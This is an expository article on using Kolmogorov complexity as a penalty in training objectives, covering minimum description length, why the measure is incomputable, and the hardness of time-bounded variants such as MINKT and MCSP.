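# Kolmogorov complexity as a penalty in training objectives, and the difficulty of computing it

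## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and how would it enter a training objective?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A run of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about ten thousand bits, because no program can be much shorter than a list of the outcomes. Mathematicians introduced the measure in the 1960s. In machine learning, it can measure how simple a model is. Training ordinarily adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that adds up its errors on a set of examples. A complexity penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the length of the model itself. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so training with such a penalty requires a substitute for it.

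The argument for penalizing complexity as well as error starts from the fact that many models fit the same examples. Grünwald gives the standard illustration in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through all of them. If the points contain noise, that polynomial typically predicts new points from the same source very badly.

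The same difficulty arises with neural networks, and Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990) connected it to program length in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 17 networks of identical design on the same 200 points in a plane. The correct label depended only on which side of a straight line a point lay, but on average one label in ten was wrong, and the positions were blurred. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet they learned visibly different functions, making between 3 and 13 errors on the training points and between 205 and 254 on 1,000 new ones. A much smaller network with no hidden units did best on the new points despite having the highest training loss. It could only draw one straight line, and it made 31 errors on the training points and 169 on the new ones, about as few as a perfect classifier would make.

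### Programs and their lengths

The straight-line network is also the one that takes the least writing to specify. To make "the least writing" exact, one has to fix a language for descriptions, and Kolmogorov complexity uses the most general kind there is, a programming language. The formal theory works with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a finite table of rules and read and write symbols on a tape. A universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine once it receives a description of that machine as part of its input. General-purpose languages such as LISP, Java and Python have the same power. Choose one universal machine U as the reference machine, and let a program be any string of bits that makes U run and then halt. Then

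K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program on which U outputs x and halts.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, work out the complexity of some familiar strings. The complexity of the first n binary digits of pi grows only like log n, since a program of fixed size can generate them given n. No string of n bits has a complexity much above n, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than this. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one string in a million. Tosses of a biased coin fall in between, because they compress to a constant fraction of their length, and the fraction depends on the bias.

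The definition requires the programs to form a prefix-free code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. Otherwise, a machine reading a stream of bits cannot determine where one message stops. For example, 0000 might be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. One simple way to make an n-bit string self-delimiting is to encode its length first by writing n 1s and then a 0, which gives a total of 2n + 1 bits. Applying the same method to the length instead of the string reduces the total to about n + 2 log₂ n + 1. Prefix-free codes satisfy the Kraft inequality, which states that the sum of 2^−length over all the codewords is at most 1. We can therefore treat 2^−length as a program's probability, and the rest of the discussion of training depends on this.

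Models are functions, so the definition has to be extended to cover them. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for any input x, to whatever precision the user requests. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to neural networks that classify. Such a network maps each input to a list of scores, one per possible label. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the scores are rational and K(f) is well defined. K(f) depends on the function, not on the weights used to compute it, so a network with a million weights that gives the same answer to every input computes a function with a very short program. Writing out the architecture and all the weights also specifies the function, so the length of that description is an upper limit on K(f), though often a very loose one.

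All of this seems to hang on the choice of language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x,

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities that the two languages give. The proof is short. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has a certain length. Write, once and for all, a LISP program that translates and runs Java. That translator followed by the Java program is a LISP description of x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator, whatever x is. Swapping the languages gives the other direction. The machine does have to accept programs in a reasonably compact form. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a machine that is universal but takes its programs as tally marks, and no constant covers the extra length there.

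Switching languages changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, so statements about how complexity grows with string length hold in every language. The exact complexity of one short string means very little, though, and on small data sets the choice of language can decide which model is selected.

### Why a loss is already a length in bits

A model that outputs probabilities also defines a way to compress data. In any probability distribution, at most two outcomes can have probability 1/2 or more, at most four can have 1/4 or more, and so on, just as there are two binary codewords of length 1 and four of length 2. By the Kraft inequality, every probability distribution P has a prefix-free code that gives each outcome x a codeword of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and an outcome with probability 1 takes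 none. Encoding a whole data set as a single outcome keeps the total loss from rounding below one bit. Conversely, the codeword lengths L(x) of any prefix-free code define numbers 2^−L(x) that sum to at most 1 and so behave as probabilities.

If the data come from P, no other code is shorter on average. Grünwald stresses that the correspondence between codes and distributions holds even when the data come from elsewhere, so one can use a code without believing that its distribution generated the data.

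Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the sum over the training examples of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, this sum is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model, so lowering the loss compresses the labels. Most software uses natural logarithms and reports an average per example, so the total in bits is the reported loss multiplied by the number of examples and divided by 0.693.

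### The penalised objective

The receiver in that story had the model for free. A two-part code drops this assumption. Shaw and colleagues describe it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both know the inputs. Alice first sends a model and then sends the labels in the code that the model defines. She looks for the model that makes the whole message shortest. Written as a training objective, with a penalty strength lambda in front of the model's length, the quantity to minimise is

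lambda × L(model) + L(data given model).

L(data given model) is the cross-entropy in bits. L(model) is the length of the model under a code that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and in the ideal version it is K(f). At lambda = 1 the two terms have equal weight, so a more complex model lowers the total if it removes more bits from the encoding of the labels than it adds to the encoding of the model.

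That setting has a second reading, in terms of Bayes's rule, which says how probable a model is in the light of data:

P(model given data) = P(data given model) × P(model) / P(data).

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) takes the negative logarithm of both sides. The product becomes a sum, and P(data) drops out because it is the same for every model. The most probable model, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, therefore minimises −log₂ P(data given model) − log₂ P(model). If the prior P(model), the probability of a model before any data arrive, is 2^−L(model), then the second term equals L(model) and the sum is the objective above with lambda = 1.

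Other values of lambda amount to other priors. At lambda = 0 the prior has no influence, and training is ordinary loss minimisation. Above 1, the prior falls off faster with length, as 2^−(lambda × L(model)), so each extra bit of model has to reduce the loss on the labels by more than lambda bits. If the software averages the loss over n examples, the penalty has to be divided by n as well, or the effective lambda is n times too large.

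### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose we have binary labels numbered 1 to 1,000, where every tenth label is 0 and the rest are 1. We can choose from three models.

A lookup table stores every label in about 1,000 bits, and Bob then needs no further bits to recover the labels. A biased coin ignores the numbering and gives each label a 0.9 chance of being 1. To specify the coin, Alice states how many 1s there are, a number between 0 and 1,000, which takes log₂ 1,001 or about 10 bits. Each 1 then takes 0.152 bits and each 0 takes 3.32 bits, so the 900 ones and 100 zeros take 469 bits. An exact rule makes the label 0 when the number is divisible by 10 and 1 otherwise. In a Python-like language, `int(i % 10 > 0)` computes the label in 15 characters, or 120 bits at 8 bits each, if the closing bracket marks the end of the program.

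| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels (the loss) | Total at lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Coin with p = 0.9 | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| Exact rule | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The table and the rule both have zero loss, although the rule predicts label 1,001 correctly and the table gives no prediction for it. The rule's total length is 880 bits shorter than the table's. The coin's total length is also shorter than the table's, even though the coin has by far the worst loss of the three.

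The ranking depends on the amount of data and on lambda. With only 100 labels in the same pattern, the table takes 100 bits, the coin about 54 and the rule still 120, so the coin ranks first. The rule overtakes it at roughly 240 labels. At 1,000 labels, the rule ranks first until lambda reaches about 4.3, where the penalty on the 110 extra bits it needs over the coin outweighs the 469 bits of loss it saves. Above a lambda of about 53, the penalty on the 10 bits for the coin's bias outweighs the loss they save, and a fair coin that needs no description ranks first with a loss of 1,000 bits.

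Even with some noise in the labels, the rule takes far fewer bits than the table. Suppose that ten labels at random are wrong. A rule that gives its predictions probability 1 now has an infinite loss, since it gave those ten labels probability zero. But Alice can add an error rate of 1 in 100 to the rule, which takes about 10 bits. The labels then take 81 bits, for a total of about 211. The table, which reproduces the ten errors, still takes 1,000.

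The 120-bit figure is meaningful only because the language was fixed before the data were seen. Once the labels are known, anyone can invent a code in which the digit 1 stands for this data set. Grünwald makes this point about random sequences, which a code designed in advance is very unlikely to compress. The figure is also the length of just one program that works, and a shorter one may exist.

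### The universal prior and minimum description length

Setting L(model) to K(f) turns the prior into 2^−K(f), the universal prior. It gives every computable function some weight and halves that weight for each extra bit in the function's shortest program. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1960 while seeking a general theory of prediction. The prior can be pictured as a universal machine running a program generated by coin tosses. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so short programs are far more likely. The form now standard for sequences adds up the contributions of all programs whose output begins with a given string. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) gives bounds showing that the negative logarithm of this sum stays close to the length of the shortest such program.

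A penalty in a training objective selects one model, whereas Solomonoff's theory averages the predictions of all of them. Even the most probable model can give a different prediction from the average. Vitányi and Li consider a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3, with probability 2/3, or 2/3, with probability 1/3. The most probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average of the two, which is 4/9.

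Vitányi and Li also study what they call ideal MDL, which minimises K(model) + K(data given model). The second term replaces the loss with the length of the shortest program that produces the data given the model. The two differ when the model misses a pattern. If the model is a fair coin, a thousand 0s in a row have a loss of 1,000 bits, the same as any other sequence of that length, but a short program can print them. The two agree when the data look random under the model, with no regularity left over. The training objective above keeps the ordinary loss, so a regularity saves bits only if the model captures it.

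Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Jorma Rissanen introduced it as a working method for statistics. Grünwald explains that MDL becomes practical when one gives up general programs for a narrower description method in which one can always find the shortest description. For polynomials, one might state the degree and then each coefficient to a chosen precision. Some regular data will then look random, because the narrower method has no short way to express the pattern. The code must still be chosen carefully within that method. The 10 bits for the coin's bias in the example are more than necessary, because a coarser grid of possible biases, with steps of about 1/√n, takes about half as many bits and hardly lengthens the description of the labels.

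Grünwald treats MDL's preference for short models as a strategy for limited data. He rejects the reading, which the Bayesian derivation can encourage, that using MDL means assuming the world is simple. If the true curve is an exponential and the candidates are polynomials, MDL picks a low degree at first and higher degrees as data accumulate, and with high probability its choices converge on the curve. This defence works in that case because polynomials can approximate the exponential as closely as one likes, but it doesn't establish which description language to start from.

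### History

Three people arrived at the central definition independently. Solomonoff, who used program length to define a prior, circulated a report in November 1960 and published the full account as *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Parts I and II* (Solomonoff, 1964). Andrei Kolmogorov, who wanted a theory of information and randomness, published in 1965 and later acknowledged Solomonoff's work, which according to Gács and Vitányi had received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. Gregory Chaitin published in 1966. Rissanen (1978), *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, brought the idea into practical statistics by using description length to estimate both the number of parameters in a time-series model and their values. Accounts of Rissanen's influences differ. Gács and Vitányi report that he built on Solomonoff, while Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not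 know Solomonoff's work at the time and was inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and Akaike's earlier criterion for choosing models.

In their 1990 paper, Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld used program length to explain generalization in neural networks, but did not add it to the loss. A deterministic learning procedure cannot produce a function much more complex than the procedure and its training data together, since those two are enough to reconstruct the function. Random starting weights break this limit because they add information unrelated to the task. Under this explanation, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, helps by reducing the random start's influence on the function. Averaging many networks removes much of the unrelated information, and the average of their 17 networks made 200 errors on the new points, fewer than any single network.

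## Why can no algorithm compute it?

A proof by contradiction shows that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. A search that runs every program in order of length, stopping at the first one that prints x, gets stuck when it reaches a program that never halts. Running the programs side by side avoids this, but a short program that is still running might print x later or might run forever, so the search can't always confirm that it has found the shortest one.

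### The proof

Suppose that some program computes K(x) for any string x. A larger program, the searcher, could use it to compute the complexity of each string in order of length, stopping to print the first one whose complexity exceeds n. Such a string exists for every n, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.

Suppose the searcher is 1,000 bits long, not counting the number n, and n is 1,000,000. That number has 20 binary digits, so it takes 2 × 20 + 1 = 41 bits in the self-delimiting code described earlier, and the complete searcher is 1,041 bits long. It prints a string that has no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer. But the searcher is itself a program for that string, which contradicts the assumption that some program computes K, so no such program exists.

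The argument works even if the searcher needs far more than a thousand bits. If it took a billion bits, n could be two billion, which takes only 63 bits to state. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* let c be the number of bits in the fixed parts of the program and derive a contradiction for any n that satisfies c + 2 log₂ n + 1 < n. Such an n always exists because log₂ n grows much more slowly than n.

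The argument is a formal version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has 19 syllables, so it seems to describe a number that by definition cannot be described that briefly. In English, the contradiction can be attributed to the vagueness of "described". The paradox disappears when descriptions are programs. The first string with a complexity above a million exists, and those words identify it, but no short program can find it.

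According to Vitányi (2020), *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, Solomonoff's 1964 papers suggested the result informally, Kolmogorov stated it in 1965 without a proof, and the first written proof was perhaps in a 1970 survey by Zvonkin and Levin. Vitányi proves a stronger theorem than the one above. An algorithm that is right whenever it answers can answer for only finitely many strings, as a finite table of correct values would. If it answered for infinitely many, the searcher could confine itself to those strings, and the same contradiction would follow.

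### The link to the halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves it for all programs. If one did, we could write a program D that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program halts when given its own text. D would then run forever if the program halts, and halt if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

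It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will ever halt. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with n above 2, and halt if they find any. The program never halts, but nobody knew that for certain until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem.

If we could solve the halting problem, we could compute K. We would list every program no longer than one that simply contains x and prints it, discard those that never halt, run the rest, and take the length of the shortest one that outputs x.

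Conversely, knowing K would let us solve the halting problem. Suppose we know K, and run all programs in parallel until every n-bit string x has come out of some program of exactly K(x) bits. Let T be the number of steps this takes. Then any program shorter than about n − 2 log₂ n − c bits, where c is a constant, will never halt if it hasn't halted by step T. If such a program halted later, running all programs for as many steps as it took would be enough to find the complexity of every n-bit string. A program shorter than n bits could then print a string of complexity n or more, which is impossible. Computing K is therefore exactly as hard as solving the halting problem, and no computable function of n gives an upper limit on T.

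### Upper bounds that never announce the answer

An algorithm can still approximate K(x) from above. Vitányi's procedure starts with the length of the program that contains x and prints it. It then runs every program up to that length for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, the recorded length never rises, and it reaches K(x) after a finite number of steps.

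No algorithm can tell whether the recorded length has reached K(x). If one could, we could compute K by raising the number of steps t until the length reached K(x). The size of the remaining error is also unknown. For any t and any error, the value at step t is too high by more than that error for infinitely many strings. Fixing t in advance gives the time-bounded complexity K^t, which is computable but can be much larger than K.

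Having the string in hand may hardly help. Vitányi cites a proof that for every length n there is a string x for which the shortest program that computes the complexity of x from x itself takes log₂ n bits, give or take a constant. Stating any number between 0 and n takes about that many bits with no help at all. (This result is for plain complexity, which drops the prefix-free requirement and differs from K by at most a multiple of log n.)

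Algorithms do better if they can return a list of candidate programs. *Short lists with short programs in short time* (Bauwens, Makhlin and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that turns any n-bit string into a list of n² programs, at least one of which prints the string and is within a constant number of bits of the shortest. For a string of 1,000 bits, that is a million candidates instead of roughly 2^1,000.

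Their construction gives each string a fixed set of n² permitted codewords. A decoder runs all programs in parallel, and whenever a k-bit program prints a string, the decoder assigns that string an unused codeword of about k bits from the string's set. The sets overlap in a way that always leaves a free codeword. The list still doesn't reveal K(x), because some of the shorter candidates may run forever without printing x.

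### No lower bounds, and a limit on proof

The searcher also rules out useful computable lower bounds on K. Suppose a program computes a number g(x) that never exceeds K(x) but is arbitrarily large for suitable strings. The searcher could then print the first x for which g(x) exceeds n. The complexity of that string would also exceed n, but for large n the searcher is shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction. Every computable lower bound on K therefore has a ceiling, as Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, and the ceiling is close to the length of the program that computes the bound. If the searcher with g inside it takes 1,000 bits plus the bits for n, then g(x) can never be more than 1,021.

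Yet most strings have high complexity. By the earlier count of short programs, fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. For k = 7, that is under 1%. The true share is smaller because some short programs never halt, some print strings of other lengths, and several may print the same string. An algorithm that answered "at least n − 7" for every n-bit string would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. But it would not be a lower bound, because a long run of zeros has complexity far below n − 7.

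Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, applied program length to mathematical proof. This work led to a theorem that limits how high a complexity can be proved for any individual string, even with a new idea for each one. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof, so a computer can also list all the theorems by generating every possible text and keeping the valid proofs. If everything the theory proves is true, then there is a fixed number L such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. The argument uses a program that searches for a proof that some string has complexity above n, then prints the string named in the first such proof. If such a proof existed for a large n, the program would be shorter than n bits and would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

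The limit L is at most roughly the length of the program that lists the theorems, so new axioms can raise it but cannot remove it. Shen roughly estimates that L is below 100,000 for formal arithmetic or set theory and most natural reference machines. If we record a million tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the resulting string has a program of 100,000 bits or fewer is at most one in 2^900,000. Yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that the string has no such program. Upper bounds are easier to prove, because one can run a program that outputs the string and count the program's bits.

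### Functions are harder than strings

A further difficulty is that a network computes a function f rather than printing a single string x. We can confirm that a program prints x by running it until it halts and comparing the output with x, but to confirm that it computes f, we would have to compare it with f on every input. A single mismatch rules the program out, but if the possible inputs are unlimited, no finite number of matches can confirm that it computes f.

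Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The *Lecture Notes* illustrate this with the function that adds 1 to a number. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P halts, returns the input plus 1. The new program computes the function exactly if P halts, so an algorithm that recognised programs for adding 1 would solve the halting problem.

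As a result, K(f) cannot be approximated even in the way K(x) can. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, no algorithm converges to it, however long it runs. The paper proposes instead using the length of the shortest program that a fixed formal theory can prove equivalent to the given one. A computer can list such proofs, so the upper bounds on this length fall to its true value. Compressing the program's text is a worse substitute, because the text may include dead code that never affects the output. A network's weight file has the same problem, since a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing to the function but still takes up space.

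Recognising the shortest programs for functions is harder than computing K(x). An oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts, would make K(x) computable. It would not be enough for functions, because it can settle whether two programs agree on any one input, but there are endlessly many inputs to check. *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (Teutsch and Zimand, 2014) cites a 1972 result by Meyer that recognising the shortest programs for functions is as hard as the halting problem for machines that already have this oracle.

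For functions, an algorithm can't always produce a short list of candidates either. *Short lists with short programs for functions* (Vereshchagin, 2014) considers algorithms that take a program and return a list guaranteed to contain a nearly shortest equivalent. For infinitely many programs, the list must be exponentially long in the length of the program. The hard cases in the proof are functions defined on a single input, so the theorem doesn't directly cover networks, which give an output for every input.

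Many networks also accept only inputs of a fixed size, so they have finitely many possible inputs. The function such a network computes can be written as one very long table, so the results for strings apply to it, and comparing outputs on every input could in principle confirm that a shorter program is correct. But there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels per pixel, too many to check. In practice, one has to either prove that the shorter program is equivalent to the network or accept agreement on a sample of inputs.

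### Consequences for training

In the objective lambda × L(model) + L(data given model), any code we can evaluate sets L(model) to the length of a description we have already found. This length is an upper bound on the model's Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), up to the constant for translating between languages, and its error is unknown. Because the error varies between models, it can change which model minimizes the objective. An equal error for every model would add the same amount to every total and leave the ranking unchanged.

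Suppose that models A and B fit the data equally well. The best known description of A takes 5 million bits, and its true complexity is 4.9 million. The best known description of B takes 6 million bits, but an undiscovered program of 300,000 bits computes the same function as B. Training with the penalty selects A, even though B is simpler. A good lower bound for A would show that it can't be compressed much further, so effort could go into compressing B instead. But Shen estimates that no proof in standard set theory could establish a lower bound of even 100,000 bits. Applied work must therefore use upper bounds, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* takes from explicit codes, probabilistic models, MDL criteria and practical compressors.

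Even if an oracle reported K(f) exactly, gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, could not minimize it. Gradient descent calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, but program length is a whole number, so it either stays the same or jumps. Changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.5038162 may barely affect the network's outputs or its cross-entropy, but it can add about 20 bits to the shortest program, which now has to contain six arbitrary digits. A search that tries many candidate models could still use K(f), because it only needs to compare their program lengths.

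## Does a time limit make it tractable?

A time limit makes Kolmogorov complexity computable, because the search can't get stuck on a program that runs forever. We can run programs from shortest to longest, stopping each at the limit, until one prints the string. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length. No known algorithm avoids that growth for all strings, and if modern cryptography is secure, no fast algorithm exists that works for all of them.

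### Two ways to charge for time

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the theory of time-bounded descriptions. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A short program that takes even one step more than t is excluded, and K^t(x) may then be as high as the length of x.

Leonid Levin's measure, confusingly written Kt, has no fixed limit and charges for time instead. Kt(x) is the smallest value of

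program length + log₂(running time), with the logarithm rounded up,

over all programs that print x. Doubling the running time costs one bit. A 100-bit program that takes 2^50 steps scores 150, and a 120-bit program that takes 2^20 steps scores 140, so Kt favours the longer program.

Exhaustive search computes both measures. As before, it starts from the program that contains the string and prints it. For K^t, we run every program no longer than this one for t steps. For Kt, we run each program until its running time would raise its score above that of the printing program.

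Searching through every program takes too long even when the programs are short. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits. A machine that tested 10^18 of them per second, roughly one per elementary operation of a leading supercomputer, would take 40,000 years. If every program could run for a million steps, the search would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could handle programs only ten bits longer in the same time. Even the 15-character rule that generated the 1,000 labels in the earlier example took 120 bits, which makes the search a million times longer than it is for 100 bits.

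### Levin search and simple neural networks

Levin published a better-organised search in 1973. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and it gives each program a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of its length. Phase i runs every program of at most i bits, allowing 2^(i−ℓ) steps to a program of ℓ bits, and checks the outputs. By the Kraft inequality, the phase takes at most 2^i steps. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps, including the check, succeeds in the phase numbered by its Kt score, ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. All the phases up to that point take fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps in total.

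Levin search is therefore slower than the best program by a factor of about 2^ℓ, which doesn't grow with the size of the problem. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes at most about four billion steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the limit is about 5 × 10^33 steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied a randomised variant to neural networks in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). His search generated programs that wrote a network's weights, and he tested each resulting network on the training examples. In one task, a network with 100 inputs and a single linear output had to output the number of inputs that were on, given only three training examples. Three examples leave most of the 100 weights undetermined, so reducing the loss alone does not favour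 the right ones. Setting every weight to 1 solves the task exactly, and a very short loop can do that. In another task, the correct output was the sum of the positions of the active inputs, which requires the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The search found short programs for both tasks, and the resulting networks were also correct on new inputs. Schmidhuber presented these as toy problems, chosen because the search was feasible for them.

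*The Speed Prior* (2002) built a penalty for running time into a prior. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in a second or in a billion years, and no algorithm can compute it. The speed prior also reduces a program's weight in proportion to its running time, so we can compute it to any chosen precision by ignoring programs that have run for long enough. AI safety researchers later took up the speed prior, and Shaw and colleagues included limits on computing resources in their training objective for Transformers, the networks behind current language models.

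### Recognising that a short program exists

Levin search still tries programs blindly. To find out whether a much faster method could exist, complexity theorists study a yes-or-no problem called MINKT. Given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, does any program of at most s bits print x within t steps? Anyone who has such a program can confirm a yes answer by running it for t steps. The input writes s and t as rows of s and t symbols, so this check takes polynomial time, meaning time within some fixed power of the input's length. MINKT is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers a computer can check in polynomial time.

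P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. If P equals NP, then MINKT is easy, so a proof that MINKT is hard would also prove that P differs from NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts that settle 372 major open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of the manuscripts brings an answer on P and NP any closer.

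The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. One example is finding out whether Facebook has a group of 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows whether MINKT is NP-complete. In July 2026, *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira) described proving that MINKT is NP-hard as a longstanding open problem, and the survey by Goldberg and colleagues still listed it as open on 14 October.

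The corresponding problem for circuits is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The task is to decide whether a circuit of at most s gates computes a given function, which is specified by a table of its outputs for all 2^n possible n-bit inputs. This is closer to machine learning than printing a string is, because a circuit computes the output for any single input. If each gate instead compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, the circuit is a discrete analogue of a neural network.

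Levin held back his 1973 paper, which also introduced NP-completeness, partly because he hoped to prove that MCSP was NP-complete. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) still listed this as unknown in March 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) catalogued 40 groups of computer science results from the October release, and neither MCSP nor MINKT appears among them. There is partial evidence in both directions. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) translated a standard NP-complete problem into MCSP in an idealised setting where everyone can consult the same random function. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, approximate versions of both problems are not NP-complete if the translations must also convert solutions, though a problem that is not NP-complete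 can still be hard.

Training data give a function's output for only some inputs. In this case, deciding whether a circuit of at most s gates agrees with all the labelled examples is known to be NP-hard, at least if the reductions from other problems may use random choices. No fast algorithm can therefore find the smallest circuit that fits arbitrary training data unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

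A result from October 2026 weakened the general case for hardness. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. The new algorithm lowers the exponent by a factor that grows roughly like the square root of log n, so it is still far from polynomial time. It also helps little with MINKT, because a formula that describes t steps of computation needs at least about t variables. Unless the time limit is very tight, trying every program of s bits is still faster.

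Proofs of hardness are scarce even where they would not settle whether P equals NP. Exponential time is enough to decide whether Kt(x) is at most s, and theorists have known for decades that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P. Yet according to the survey, nobody has proved that this problem is one of them. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, proved hardness without unproven assumptions for a variant of Kt. In this variant, a program may guess as it runs, as long as every successful guess leads to the same string.

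Training requires the program itself, but a fast algorithm for MINKT would only determine whether one exists. For NP-complete problems, yes-or-no answers are enough to build a solution. For example, if we could ask whether some suitable 100-bit program begins with 0, we could fix the first bit, ask about the second, and have the whole program after 100 questions. But a MINKT question can't specify how the program begins. If MINKT were NP-complete, we could translate these questions into MINKT questions about other strings. Without that result, no general method is known for finding the program from yes-or-no answers to MINKT questions.

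### Why a fast estimator would break cryptography

The strongest evidence that K^t is hard to compute comes from cryptography. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. They exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses.

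Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its code takes 10,000 bits. The code and seed together form a program for the output, so every output has a K^t of at most about 10,256 bits, as long as t gives the generator time to finish. The K^t of a million real coin tosses is almost certainly close to a million bits. A fast estimator of K^t could therefore tell the two apart even if it were wrong by 400,000 bits. But by definition, no fast test can reliably distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from random bits. So if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can reliably estimate K^t, even roughly.

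In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved a much tighter connection, that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, where t is a suitable polynomial in the length of the string. "Mildly hard" means that for some fixed polynomial p, every fast algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, once n is large enough. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, counts the theorem among several known results that restate hardness conjectures in terms of description length.

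The million-bit generator is not enough to show that one-way functions make K^t mildly hard. It has at most 2^256 outputs among 2^1,000,000 strings, so an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right about almost every string. Liu and Pass built a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and whose outputs make up at least an inverse-polynomial fraction of all strings of their length. An algorithm that errs on few enough strings must be right about many of these outputs, so it can tell them from random strings.

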